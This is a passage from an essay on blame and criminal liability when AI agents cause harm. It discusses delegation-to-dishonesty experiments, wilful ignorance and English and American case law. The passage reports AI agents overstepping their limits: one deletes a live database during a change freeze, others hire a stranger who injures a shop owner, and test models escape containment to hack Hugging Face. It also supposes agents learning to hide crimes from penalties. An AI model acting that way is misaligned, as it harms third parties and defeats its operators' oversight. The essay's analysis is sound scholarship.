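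Even operators who try to keep up may not manage it. In *The responsibility gap*, a paper on machines that learn, Matthias (2004) points out that people can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do or acts too fast for them. An agent may also work out of sight, so that people learn of a fault too late to step in. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a live database during a declared freeze on changes. The company behind the agent responded with technical barriers, such as separating test data from live data and adding a planning-only mode.

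Someone who watches an agent but always agrees with it adds no protection. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control room whose alarm system is so much better than its human operator that a rational operator would always obey it, which makes the operator's own contribution to the outcome zero. Similarly, a wholesaler who approves whatever the agent proposes contributes nothing by supervising it, but did give the original instruction, without which nobody would have visited the shop.

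### Confused operators also fail

An operator's ignorance can protect victims, because people who don't understand a crime are worse at committing it. They are also less able to check an agent's work, so they are more likely to rely on it when it is faulty.

No published study seems to compare how often agents fail for operators who understand the work and for those who don't. Such a study would also have to measure the harm to victims, because a crime that fails for the offender can still be a disaster for the victim, as when JADEPUFFER's agent failed to save the encryption key.

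Some invented numbers show how the two effects trade off. Suppose that out of 100 operators who understand their agents, 50 extort $1,000 each and 5 cause an injury they didn't intend. Out of 100 confused operators, only 20 get the money, but 15 cause an injury. If an injury is as bad as losing $10,000, the first group does $100,000 of harm (50 × $1,000 + 5 × $10,000) and the confused group does $170,000. The totals would be equal if the confused operators caused 8 injuries instead of 15. So confusion is safer only if most failures are harmless, which seems more likely for a badly written program than for a stranger sent to somebody's shop.

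### Helpers who refuse

Before AI agents, someone who couldn't carry out a crime alone had to ask other people for help, and they could say no. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people and machines refuse a dishonest request.

The main experiments used a die-roll task, a common way to measure cheating. A participant sees a die roll on a screen, reports the number and earns one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35 over ten rounds, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60.

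In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for a human and for a language model to report die rolls on their behalf. Another 975 people acted as the human agents. They could earn up to 50 cents by doing what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. A later experiment replaced the die with a tax game, in which people reported their earnings and 35% of the reported amount went to the Red Cross.

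Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, and many of those who refused reported the true numbers instead. The language models followed about 60% of these instructions in the tax game and about 95% in the die-roll task.

This difference grows when a plan needs several helpers. Suppose it needs three, who decide independently. If each agrees 40% of the time, all three agree in about 6% of cases (0.4³). At 95%, all three agree in about 86%.

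A determined offender would replace anyone who refused. If 40% of people agree, filling three places means asking 7.5 people on average. The 4.5 who refuse will have heard the proposal, and any of them might warn the victim or call the police. A language model that refuses doesn't alert people nearby, although its provider may notice.

The comparison has weaknesses. The human agents were a broad sample of Americans, whereas gangs choose people they expect to agree. The models, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now old. Newer models vary widely in how often they refuse harmful tasks, as Sun and colleagues found in their phone tests. Providers can therefore restore some of the resistance that human helpers used to offer.

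Köbis and colleagues tested whether adding a warning would stop AI models from misreporting die rolls when users asked them to cheat. The most effective warning was a flat ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instruction. A general reminder about fairness and integrity worked well on GPT-4, but the other three models still mostly cheated. The ban is hard to use more widely because somebody has to foresee each kind of wrongdoing and write a rule against it.

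### A vague goal

The same researchers also examined what people ask for. They divided 597 participants into four groups. One group reported the die rolls themselves, and the other three each used a different way of delegating the reporting to a simple program.

| How participants gave their instructions | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No delegation: they reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
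| Explicit rules: they chose what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Training data: they picked a set of examples for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| A goal: they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the levels of honesty were almost the same.

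Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. People have to spell out the lie when they write the rule "if the die shows a one, report a six", but they can leave it to the machine when they turn a dial towards profit. This explanation fits the order of the results well. The drop from 95% to 75% is more surprising, because explicit rules leave nothing to the machine, and the researchers hadn't predicted it.

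The 15% figure probably exaggerates how many people wanted to cheat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who turned it at random would have counted as honest about 14% of the time. Some participants may have picked a middle setting because it felt like a sensible compromise. But the result also held when the researchers relabelled the dial and when they measured the reported numbers directly, so the dial's design may not explain all of it.

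Operators of today's agents mostly type their instructions. When participants typed theirs in the die-roll task, about 25% of the instructions were dishonest by the participants' own account, which is close to the rate with explicit rules. They didn't ask the machine to cheat significantly more than they asked the human. In the tax game, people wanted slightly less of their income declared by machines (82.9%) than by human agents (85.0%). Delegating to a machine may therefore matter less than how vague the instruction can be. "Make the shop owner pay by Friday" is typed, but it is closer to the dial than to a rule because it specifies only a result.

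### Choosing not to look

Eva's behaviour is common in milder settings. In *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave people a chance to avoid learning how their choices affected someone else. Spiekermann (2013) describes the experiment's design and results in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*.

In the basic version, a person chooses between option A, which pays them $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which pays each of them $5. Most people (74%) gave up a dollar and chose the fair option.

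In the other version, the chooser still gets $6 from A and $5 from B, but there is an even chance that the stranger's payments are swapped, so that A gives the stranger $5 and B gives $1. In that case A is better for both. The chooser can find out with one free click, but 44% didn't click, and 86% of those took the $6. Among people who clicked and learned that A would give the stranger only $1, just 25% chose it.

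One reading is that many people want to seem fair, even to themselves, more than they want to be fair. Spiekermann describes another reading, that some people may sincerely believe fairness requires less of them when they are uncertain. That belief is harder to accept when they could find out the facts for free. Spiekermann argues that people have a duty to find out the facts when doing so is easy and likely to lead to a better outcome.

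The finding has held up well. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, combined 14 studies and found that 1,492 of 3,332 participants (45%) stayed ignorant. The rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%, and some other experiments found no effect. Grossman and Hua also note that some people stay ignorant because they aren't paying attention, not because they are avoiding the information.

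The default makes a large difference to how many people stay ignorant. In an experiment reported in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014), 45% of people stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the facts, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to stay ignorant.

If operators behave similarly, an agent that hides its plan behind a link will leave many more of them uninformed than one that opens with a sentence such as "this step may injure the shop owner". Showing the warning would remove Eva's excuse and might stop her. It would have no effect on Anna. In Dana and colleagues' experiment, a quarter of the people who saw the conflict still took the extra dollar.

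### From 25 cents to a broken arm

The stakes in these experiments were tiny. A participant who cheated as much as possible in the die-roll task gained 25 cents from a research budget, and nobody risked prison. The tax game is a little closer to real wrongdoing, because cheating took money from a charity that most participants supported.

Köbis and colleagues point out that cheating on die rolls predicts behaviour outside the laboratory, such as dodging fares, misbehaving at school and selling deceptively, which is a good reason to take the task seriously as a measure of everyday dishonesty. But none of those acts is violent, and a person who lies about a die roll for 25 cents may still be horrified by someone's arm being broken.

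We therefore shouldn't apply the percentages to extortion or terrorism, or conclude from them that honest people become six times rarer when they give an agent a vague goal. Most people who plan a serious crime have also already decided to do wrong, and a terrorist may even be proud of the attack, so easing their conscience makes little difference.

The psychological mechanism is more likely to carry over, and it matters most for people who are close to committing a crime. A wholesaler who could never hire a thug might type a sentence that leads an agent to hire one. Vagueness may plausibly appeal more to people when the act is worse, because there is more guilt to avoid, but the experiments didn't test this.

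The gap between human and machine helpers could also be wider for violence, because ordinary people would presumably refuse to hurt a stranger far more often than they refuse to misreport a die roll. But criminal networks already find teenagers who will hurt strangers, so an agent may replace a willing helper instead of a reluctant one.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers had been arguing about blame for the acts of unpredictable machines long before the current agents existed. Matthias gave the problem its name. His argument has five steps:

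1. People are responsible for a result only if they knew the relevant facts and had control, which means that they could choose freely among different actions in the light of those facts.
2. The operator of an ordinary machine has this control, because the manual says what the machine will do. If the machine does something else because of a flaw, the manufacturer is responsible.
3. A machine that learns while it works changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict or control everything it does.
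4. It is therefore unjust to hold either of them responsible for what they couldn't control.
5. Society isn't willing to give up such machines, so it faces more and more harms for which nobody is responsible.

In one of his examples, an owner who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it injures a child as it runs around the flat. Its makers never programmed it to gallop, and the parents couldn't have known that it would.

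The argument fits today's agents fairly well, though for a slightly different reason. A language model usually doesn't retrain itself during use, but its choices depend on web pages, messages and errors that nobody could have listed in advance. Krook applies the argument to a case close to David's, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime while pursuing it. If neither the user nor the developer could predict the crime, there may be nobody to blame.

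In Matthias's examples, nobody wants the harm, whereas Anna and Ben both knew that the agent would have the owner hurt. They didn't control the details, but a person who knowingly causes an injury doesn't need to control how it happens to be responsible for it. The responsibility gap arises mainly in cases of misalignment, and it gives people who misuse agents little excuse.

An anonymous operator who sends an agent to rob a shop is to blame even if the police never learn who they are. Such a failure to find the culprit is different from the gap, though the two are easily confused.

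### Answering for the risk

Critics mostly dispute the idea that people must control a process to be responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a hypothetical driver with epilepsy who knows that a seizure is possible, drives anyway and injures a cyclist during one. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but is responsible for the injury because they knowingly took the risk. By the same reasoning, an officer who arms a child soldier is responsible when the child kills civilians.

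This reply is strong because it doesn't require the operator to predict the exact harm. Someone who knows that a machine goes wrong 3 times in 100 has the knowledge they need to decide whether to take the chance. Matthias dismisses such reliability statistics as beside the point because a figure such as 97% doesn't guarantee that the machine won't err, but a person can knowingly take a risk without that guarantee.

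Courts have long dealt with a simpler version of the problem. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) recounts *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack at the edge of his land. His neighbour repeatedly told him it was a fire hazard, and he replied that he would chance it. He couldn't predict when the hay would catch fire or control where the flames went, but he had good reason to expect a fire.

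Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, go further and argue that responsibility gaps don't exist. If nobody could have known better, the harm was an accident and nobody is to blame. If somebody could have prevented it by choosing differently earlier, that person is indirectly to blame, as a drunk is for what they do after drinking. They think the real problem is a lack of control, which exposes people to risks that somebody should reduce.

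Some supporters of this reply accept that it has limits. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* allows that a gap in responsibility may remain if nobody could have foreseen the harm. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a factory that builds cars by itself after a person presses a button. The person is responsible if the factory builds an ordinary car. But if the robots invent a substitute for a missing part, Calderonio thinks it may be too much to blame the person for everything that follows.

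Luck also complicates the appeal to risk. Suppose David had a twin who took the same risk with the same agent, but the twin's agent sent a polite letter and got the money. If David is responsible only for taking the risk, he deserves no more blame than his twin. Most people would blame David more because somebody got hurt, but the appeal to risk doesn't by itself explain why they should.

The same chapter adds that a gap might not matter much, because an engineer can often stop a machine from repeating its mistake without anyone being punished. This reasoning suits a faulty robot dog, but it works less well when a person wanted the harm, because repairing one agent leaves that person free to try another.

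### How much blame each deserves

Anna deserves full blame for the broken arm. Ben deserves about as much, because he accepted the injury and lacked only the details. Similarly, someone who pays for a beating is just as guilty if they never meet the attacker.

Clara set out to frighten a person who owed her money, so she did wrong before anyone went to the shop. Her responsibility for the injured arm depends on whether she should have foreseen that an agent told to get results might go beyond verbal threats. She probably should have, since she had already decided that fear was an acceptable way to get them.

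David's case is the hardest. He asked for something lawful and expected a polite reminder. If agents almost never did such things and his had a good record, this looks like an accident. If he had heard of agents hiring strangers and deceiving people, he was careless to give one a deadline and a payment card without any limits. As such stories become better known, people like David will find it harder to say they couldn't have foreseen it. He could also easily have read the plan, though people reasonably check less when they suspect nothing.

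Eva did suspect something. Her duty to find out was much stronger, because she had a specific reason to think someone would get hurt and could have checked in a minute. One could say in her defence that she might not have been able to read about the violence and go ahead, as Anna did. But that also means the owner might have escaped injury if Eva had read the plan. Her ignorance does little to excuse her, because she avoided the one piece of information that might have changed her mind.

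People may still judge the operator more gently than she deserves. Grossman and Hua cite an experiment in which ignorance reduced blame, and an operator who expects this has another reason not to find out what her agent is doing.

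## Criminal liability for acts the operator did not order or understand

Blame can be a matter of degree, but a criminal court has to decide whether the operator committed a particular offence under that country's law. English and American courts have long convicted people who left the physical part of a crime to others, though not always under the same rules.

### Act and guilty mind

A crime usually requires a wrongful act (actus reus) and a guilty mind (mens rea). *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on American law, argues that when an AI agent does the harmful thing, there is no guilty mind "at the point of action". But a guilty mind can come earlier. For example, someone who sets a trap in the morning can be guilty of the injury it causes at night.

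The law grades states of mind by how closely they connect a person to the harm. The five wholesalers, who all typed the same sentence before a stranger broke the shop owner's arm, fit roughly like this:

| State of mind | Meaning | Who fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | Wanting the harm, or choosing it as a means to something else | Anna, who approved a plan to have the owner hurt |
| Knowledge | Being aware of the facts that make the act criminal | Ben, who expected the agent to have the owner hurt |
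| Recklessness | Knowing of a substantial and unjustified risk and taking it | Eva, who suspected violence and didn't look |
| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have | David, who expected a polite reminder, and perhaps Clara, who expected only threats |

These definitions are American, but English law has similar levels. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for American lawyers, explains that a person can act knowingly without knowing that the act is illegal. Therefore, a wholesaler who knows that his agent is threatening a debtor usually can't defend himself by saying he thought the threats were legal.

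Negligence is rarely enough to convict someone of a violent crime. In England, killing someone through negligence can be a crime, but only if the negligence is very serious, and there is no general offence of injuring someone through carelessness. In England, David would probably face a civil claim for compensation rather than a prosecution.

### Crimes committed through someone else

In criminal law, an "innocent agent" is a person who carries out the act of a crime without a guilty mind, used by someone who has one. The term is much older than AI. Krook recounts the sixteenth-century English case of *Saunders and Archer*, in which a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murder.

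*Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) describes the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy's proposal to extend the idea to AI systems. A court could reach the same result by treating the agent as a tool, like a gun. Just Security takes a similar view of American law, under which a user who commits a crime with AI is as guilty as one who commits it without it.

In the shop owner's case, a person did the pushing. If he meant to hurt the owner, he is the principal, meaning the person who commits the crime. Anna and Ben are then probably accessories, because they used the agent to encourage him. The difference matters little in England, where an Act of 1861 lets courts punish an accessory as a principal. Ben's ignorance of the details doesn't help him, because according to the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016), an accessory doesn't have to encourage "a particular way of committing"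 a crime.

The same is broadly true of computer crime. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, cite the American case *United States v. Morris* (1991), about a program that copied itself across university, government and military computers. Its creator gave it no further directions after releasing it, but the appeal court upheld his conviction. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) notes that Britain's basic hacking offence requires an "intent to secure access" to a program or data. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, this intent need not concern any particular computer, so a gang that sends an agent to break into companies can't defend itself by saying it didn't know which ones the agent would choose.

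Krook suggests convicting a criminal user as an accessory or for conspiracy. Both routes are awkward if no other person took part. An accessory helps with somebody else's offence, and an AI agent can't commit one. A conspiracy needs an agreement between at least two people. It would be simpler to charge the user as the principal, acting through a tool.

Innocent agency lets a court attribute to the operator an act that the operator didn't perform, but it doesn't make up for a missing guilty mind. It therefore doesn't make Clara guilty of the injury or David guilty of anything. Eva's liability depends on how a court treats her decision not to look.

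### Refusing to find out

The best-known American test for wilful blindness comes from a dispute about deep fryers. A company called Pentalpha copied a rival's fryer, choosing a model sold overseas, where products usually carry no American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it could sell its version, without mentioning that it was a copy. In the US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), the judges ruled that a jury could treat Pentalpha as having known about the patent. This was a civil case, but they took the doctrine from criminal law. It has two requirements:

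1. The defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Eva may not meet the first requirement. She thought the agent "might well" use violence, which could mean a chance of 30% or 90%. If she meant 30%, she was probably only reckless, and the US Supreme Court deliberately defined wilful blindness to require more than recklessness.

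She has a weaker defence on the second requirement because she closed the plan. An operator who never clicks a link to the plan has a better defence. The judges rejected a lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" partly because it didn't require any active effort to stay ignorant. An agent that shows its plan at the start would therefore make it easier to convict operators who dismiss the plan.

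Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in his dissent that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges shouldn't widen a statute by analogy. It's a fair point about who should make the law. The usual answer is that people who deliberately avoid the truth are as much to blame as people who know it, and English courts have accepted a version of the doctrine since the nineteenth century.

Anna and Ben already knew about the violence, so prosecutors wouldn't need the doctrine. It doesn't apply to Clara or David, who avoided nothing.

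### When the agent goes further

Suppose two people set out to commit a burglary and one of them commits a murder. For about 30 years, English courts followed *Chan Wing-Siu*, a 1985 decision on an appeal from Hong Kong. Under that rule, the other burglar was guilty of the murder too if he had foreseen that his partner might kill and carried on anyway.

Krook relies on this rule when he writes that a user whose agent commits a larger crime of the same kind will be responsible if the user foresaw it as a "possible" outcome. That has not been the law in England and Wales since 2016.

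Ameen Jogee stood outside a house in Leicester, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting encouragement, while his friend Mohammed Hirsi fatally stabbed a man inside. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he took part and realised that Hirsi might use the knife to do serious harm. The UK Supreme Court decided that this test, which dated from 1985, was wrong. An accomplice must intend to help with the crime, and foreseeing it is only evidence of that intent. The court added that Jogee was guilty of at least manslaughter.

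An accessory's intention can be conditional. Armed robbers may hope that nobody resists, but a jury can find that they intended to shoot if somebody did. If Clara had told her agent to frighten the owner first and then do whatever it took, a jury might find that she intended violence as a last resort.

Clara didn't foresee that anyone would touch the owner, so she wouldn't be guilty of the injury under either rule. The threats may themselves be a crime. The change in the law would have helped her if she had thought violence was possible and carried on. Eva did foresee violence, but she had only asked for payment of a real debt, so there was no first crime for her to join. Prosecutors would have to persuade a jury that she intended violence if the owner didn't pay. David neither foresaw nor intended any crime.

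If the owner had died, Clara might have been guilty of manslaughter. In England, helping with an unlawful act is enough if any sober and reasonable person would realise that the act carried a risk of some harm. Sending a man to frighten a debtor probably qualifies, but sending a frightening email may not. The law makes an exception for an overwhelming act that nobody in the defendant's position could have contemplated, and an operator might rely on it when an agent does something bizarre.

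*Jogee* concerns human accomplices. If Clara's agent flew a drone through the shop window, the agent would be her tool, not an accomplice. Recklessness is enough for the English offence of damaging property, so she could be guilty if she knew the agent might do it. If she had sent a friend instead, prosecutors would have to prove that she intended to encourage the damage. English law could therefore be stricter when people delegate to machines than when they delegate to friends.

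Courts in Australia and Hong Kong declined to follow *Jogee*, so Krook's version remains closer to the law there.

### Offences of preparing and supporting terrorism

Someone who plans an attack can commit a serious crime even if the attack never comes close to happening. Section 5 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to do anything in preparation for an act of terrorism with the intention of committing one or helping someone else to. The person need not have chosen a particular attack. Instructing an agent could count as preparation, even if the agent refuses or writes a useless plan.

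British law defines terrorism partly by its political, religious, racial or ideological cause. The five wholesalers only want their money, so terrorism law does not apply to them. But someone in the same position as any of them could be acting for such a cause.

Anna's counterpart approves an agent's plan for an attack. Ben's counterpart tells an agent to arrange an attack and leaves the details to it. Both are guilty as soon as they begin, and it is no defence that Ben's counterpart doesn't know the method. Clara's counterpart wants only to threaten the public with a massacre, but that may also be enough for guilt, because the British definition of terrorism includes threatening serious violence as well as using it.

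Eva's counterpart asks an agent to raise money for a cause and avoids finding out where the money goes. Section 5 may not apply, since she doesn't intend an attack. But another British offence covers people who help make money available when they have "reasonable cause to suspect" that it may be used for terrorism. Even David's counterpart, who suspects nothing, could commit that offence if he had information that would have made a reasonable person suspicious.

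American law has similar offences of "material support". One requires the supporter to know or intend that the support will be used for certain violent crimes. Another bans support for designated foreign terrorist organisations if the supporter knows that the organisation is designated or engages in terrorism, even with no particular attack in mind. Someone who ran an agent to translate texts under Islamic State's direction could be guilty even if no attack followed.

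These offences let the police act on a conversation or a plan before anyone gets hurt. They also bring courts close to punishing thoughts, because the outward act may be trivial. The prosecution then mainly has to prove that the person meant it, which is hard when the evidence is violent fantasies typed to a chatbot.

### Krook's twenty outcomes

Krook considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and a hired tasker would each be liable in five scenarios, mainly under English law.

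| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent told to make money sets up a pyramid scheme | No | No | No | Depends |
| A user orders a crime | Yes | No | Possibly | Depends |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| A group of users instructs the agent | Depends | No | Unlikely | Depends |
| One agent brings in others, which hire people | Depends | No | Very unlikely | Depends |

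By his count, someone is clearly liable in 1 of the 20 outcomes, someone is liable under certain conditions in 10, and no one is liable in 9. He concludes that there is a clear responsibility gap and a need for reform.

The table contains one "yes", eight conditional answers, two answers of "unlikely", one of "very unlikely" and eight versions of "no". Krook's totals match the table if he counted the "unlikely" answers as conditional and the "very unlikely" one as a "no".

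Five of the eight "no" answers are for the AI agent itself, which the law treats as property, so they are not evidence of a gap in liability. Another is for a user nobody can identify, who may well be guilty but hard to find. Only the other two, for the user and the developer in the pyramid scheme, could point to a gap, and the user's "no" depends on Krook's assumption that the user had no guilty mind at all. A user who had seen the agent break the law before might be reckless.

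The share of empty cells is also a poor measure of how much crime would go unpunished. Only one person has to be guilty for a crime to be punished, and in an ordinary robbery the gun, its maker and the van rental company may all be free of blame. The five scenarios also aren't equally common. Krook's table better supports the narrower claim that the law has trouble assigning liability when an agent turns a lawful instruction into a crime.

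### What taskers have to know

A tasker's liability depends mostly on what they knew. In the English case *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder sold a house for £250 more than the law allowed and took the extra in advance. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale didn't know about the payment, and the appeal court quashed their convictions for helping him. A tasker who rents a van without knowing about the robbery is in much the same position.

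A tasker who knows what kind of crime is planned can be liable for helping with it without knowing the details. In *Maxwell* (1978), a case from Northern Ireland, a member of a paramilitary group guided a car to a country inn. He knew that the men in it were going to attack the inn, but not whether they would use guns, a bomb or fire. The courts held that he had helped with the bombing.

Many taskers would be somewhere between those cases. Someone who collects a parcel for an oddly high fee may vaguely suspect a crime, which is not enough to make them an accessory in England. If they are almost sure the job is criminal and deliberately avoid asking, their wilful blindness may count as knowledge.

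The stranger who pushed the shop owner has no such defence if he did it on purpose. He is guilty whether a gang, an AI agent or nobody told him to do it. It doesn't matter that a court can't convict the AI that hired him.

Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person in England and Wales can commit an offence by doing something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, intending to encourage or assist it, even if nobody goes on to commit the crime. A tasker who knowingly rents a getaway van may therefore be guilty even if the user calls off the robbery. Krook writes that taskers would be immune in that case unless they had encouraged the robbery, but he cites a Law Commission report from 2006, before Parliament changed the law.

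Krook points out that when the operator is anonymous, taskers may be the only people the police can identify, which gives the authorities a reason to pursue them. Something similar happened in Arizona after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the backup driver, who had been watching a streaming service.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

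In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company's experimental agents escaped containment more than 80 times and launched unauthorised cyberattacks (Katz, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, 2026). The state also accuses OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Florida had already sued the company over what its Attorney General's Office called the concealed dangers of ChatGPT.

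Nobody has proved California's allegations in court, but OpenAI has described one such escape. In July 2026 it tested its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced, in an environment with a single link to outside software. The models found a flaw in that software, reached the internet and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days.

Nobody at OpenAI appears to have wanted Hugging Face's data, so there was no criminal operator like Anna or Ben. California has brought a civil suit, which is easier to win than a prosecution would be because the state doesn't have to prove that anyone intended a break-in.

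Cohen and colleagues think a prosecutor could plausibly argue recklessness under the main American hacking law, because OpenAI had turned safeguards down and left a connection open. But the provision they rely on applies to someone who "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorization and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access. *Morris* doesn't remove the need to prove intentional access, since the defendant had designed his program to enter other people's computers. No American court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

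British prosecutors would also have to prove intent. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* therefore points to a possible gap in the law for people who recklessly or negligently release a system that can do real harm.

A malicious operator gains little from these difficulties, because someone who tells an agent to steal data has the intention that OpenAI appears to have lacked. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize hacking prosecutions involving AI, including cases in which people use agents to take data for criminal purposes.

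### Strict liability for known risks

Krook proposes holding users and taskers strictly liable for risks that have become common knowledge, so that prosecutors wouldn't have to prove a guilty mind. He compares a user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under England's Animals Act 1971. If it were common knowledge that agents sometimes hired thugs, David would be liable for the broken arm because he gave an agent a payment card and a deadline.

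The main objection is that this would criminalise people who meant no harm and may have been no more careless than other users. The Animals Act is also a weak precedent, because it makes keepers pay compensation but doesn't punish them. Krook himself concedes that if agents misbehave only rarely and at random, their users would have no reason to think them dangerous.

Existing law can punish people who ignore clear warnings. In *People v. Knoller*, two large dogs killed a neighbour of their owner, Marjorie Knoller. She had heard repeated warnings, and the dogs had threatened or attacked people and other animals about 30 times. California's Supreme Court held that a person who knowingly endangers someone's life can be guilty of murder without intending to kill. An operator whose agent had already hurt several people might be in a similar position.

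Krook also suggests making it an offence to deliberately bypass an AI model's safeguards. This would target a choice the user actually made, but it might also apply to researchers who test safeguards to improve them.

### Duties on developers

American prosecutors can rarely convict a company for crimes its customers commit with its product. Just Security compares two cases. Managers of the classified-ads site Backpage edited prostitution ads and coached advertisers on how to get around the site's rules, and several of them were convicted or pleaded guilty. The delivery company FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after official warnings, but it treated the pharmacies like any other customer. The government dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial.

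An AI company that sells a general-purpose agent looks much more like FedEx. A Justice Department official said in 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". The US Supreme Court similarly held in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) that civil liability for aiding terrorism requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong.

Krook would make developers strictly liable when their agents cause large-scale harm to society, as some chemical manufacturers are for pollution. He would also borrow the Australian idea of "systems intentionality", which lets a court infer a company's state of mind from its policies and procedures. A company that released agents without testing them could then be found reckless even if no individual manager was.

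Developers can object to strict liability because years of research haven't stopped people from getting round safeguards, so the law would punish even a company that had done everything possible. A duty to take particular precautions would be fairer and would give companies a reason to take them, but somebody has to decide what those precautions are. In England, professionals can usually defend themselves by showing that they followed a practice their profession accepts, as long as that practice is logically defensible. If AI companies set their own standard in this way, they may set it low.

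*AI Crime*, a German research project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, proposes punishing both people who fail to build a legal compliance mechanism into their agents and people who delegate to an agent carelessly. David might then be guilty because he set no limits, even though he had no idea that anyone would get hurt.

### Agents that obey the law

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design agents to obey human laws. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that such an agent would refuse to break the law even when doing so would benefit the person it works for. The proposal is based on the law for human agents, such as employees, who remain responsible for their own crimes even when they follow orders. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) similarly argues that an AI agent should be loyal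 to its user except when its actions would break the law.

In an article for Lawfare, O'Keefe and colleagues contrast these agents with "AI henchmen", which O'Keefe describes as perfectly loyal and willing to break the law for whoever gives the orders. The proposal for law-following agents is the most useful one against misuse, because it could stop the crime instead of only deciding whom to punish afterwards. Under it, Anna's agent would refuse to hire the stranger, and so would David's.

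Its main weakness is that an agent can't obey the law without knowing the facts, such as whether the shop owner owes the money or what an errand in a larger plot is for. People who run open-weight models can remove the restraint, and some governments might use it to make agents enforce unjust laws.

### Deterrence aimed at the AI

Nerantzi and Sartor (2024), in *Hard AI Crime*, start from cases in which nobody deserves punishment. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They would leave criminal law aside and deter the agent itself, by building it to count penalties as costs. In the simplest economic model of crime, such an agent refrains only if

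chance of a penalty × size of the penalty > gain from the crime.

If the gain is $10,000 and the chance of a penalty is 2%, the penalty has to exceed $500,000 to outweigh the gain. Such a penalty can deter an agent that has no conscience or fear of prison, if the agent's calculation includes it.

But the agent could also avoid penalties by lowering its chance of getting caught, so sanctions might make it better at hiding crimes. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) gives three further reasons why sanctions might fail. Developers may not want to build in penalties that cost them business, people may be unable to shut down agents more capable than themselves, and an agent's motives may be too unlike a human's for threats to work. The proposal also does little to prevent misuse, since a gang would prefer an agent that ignores the penalties.

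Punishing an AI after a crime is harder still. Krook notes that if a court banned one instance of a model, its user could open a new chat, while a ban on the whole model would affect everyone else who uses it. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* argues that such punishment is coherent in theory but rejects it because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would need. It recommends modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people instead, perhaps with wider civil liability. Wider civil liability could require David to pay for the shop owner's broken arm without a criminal conviction.
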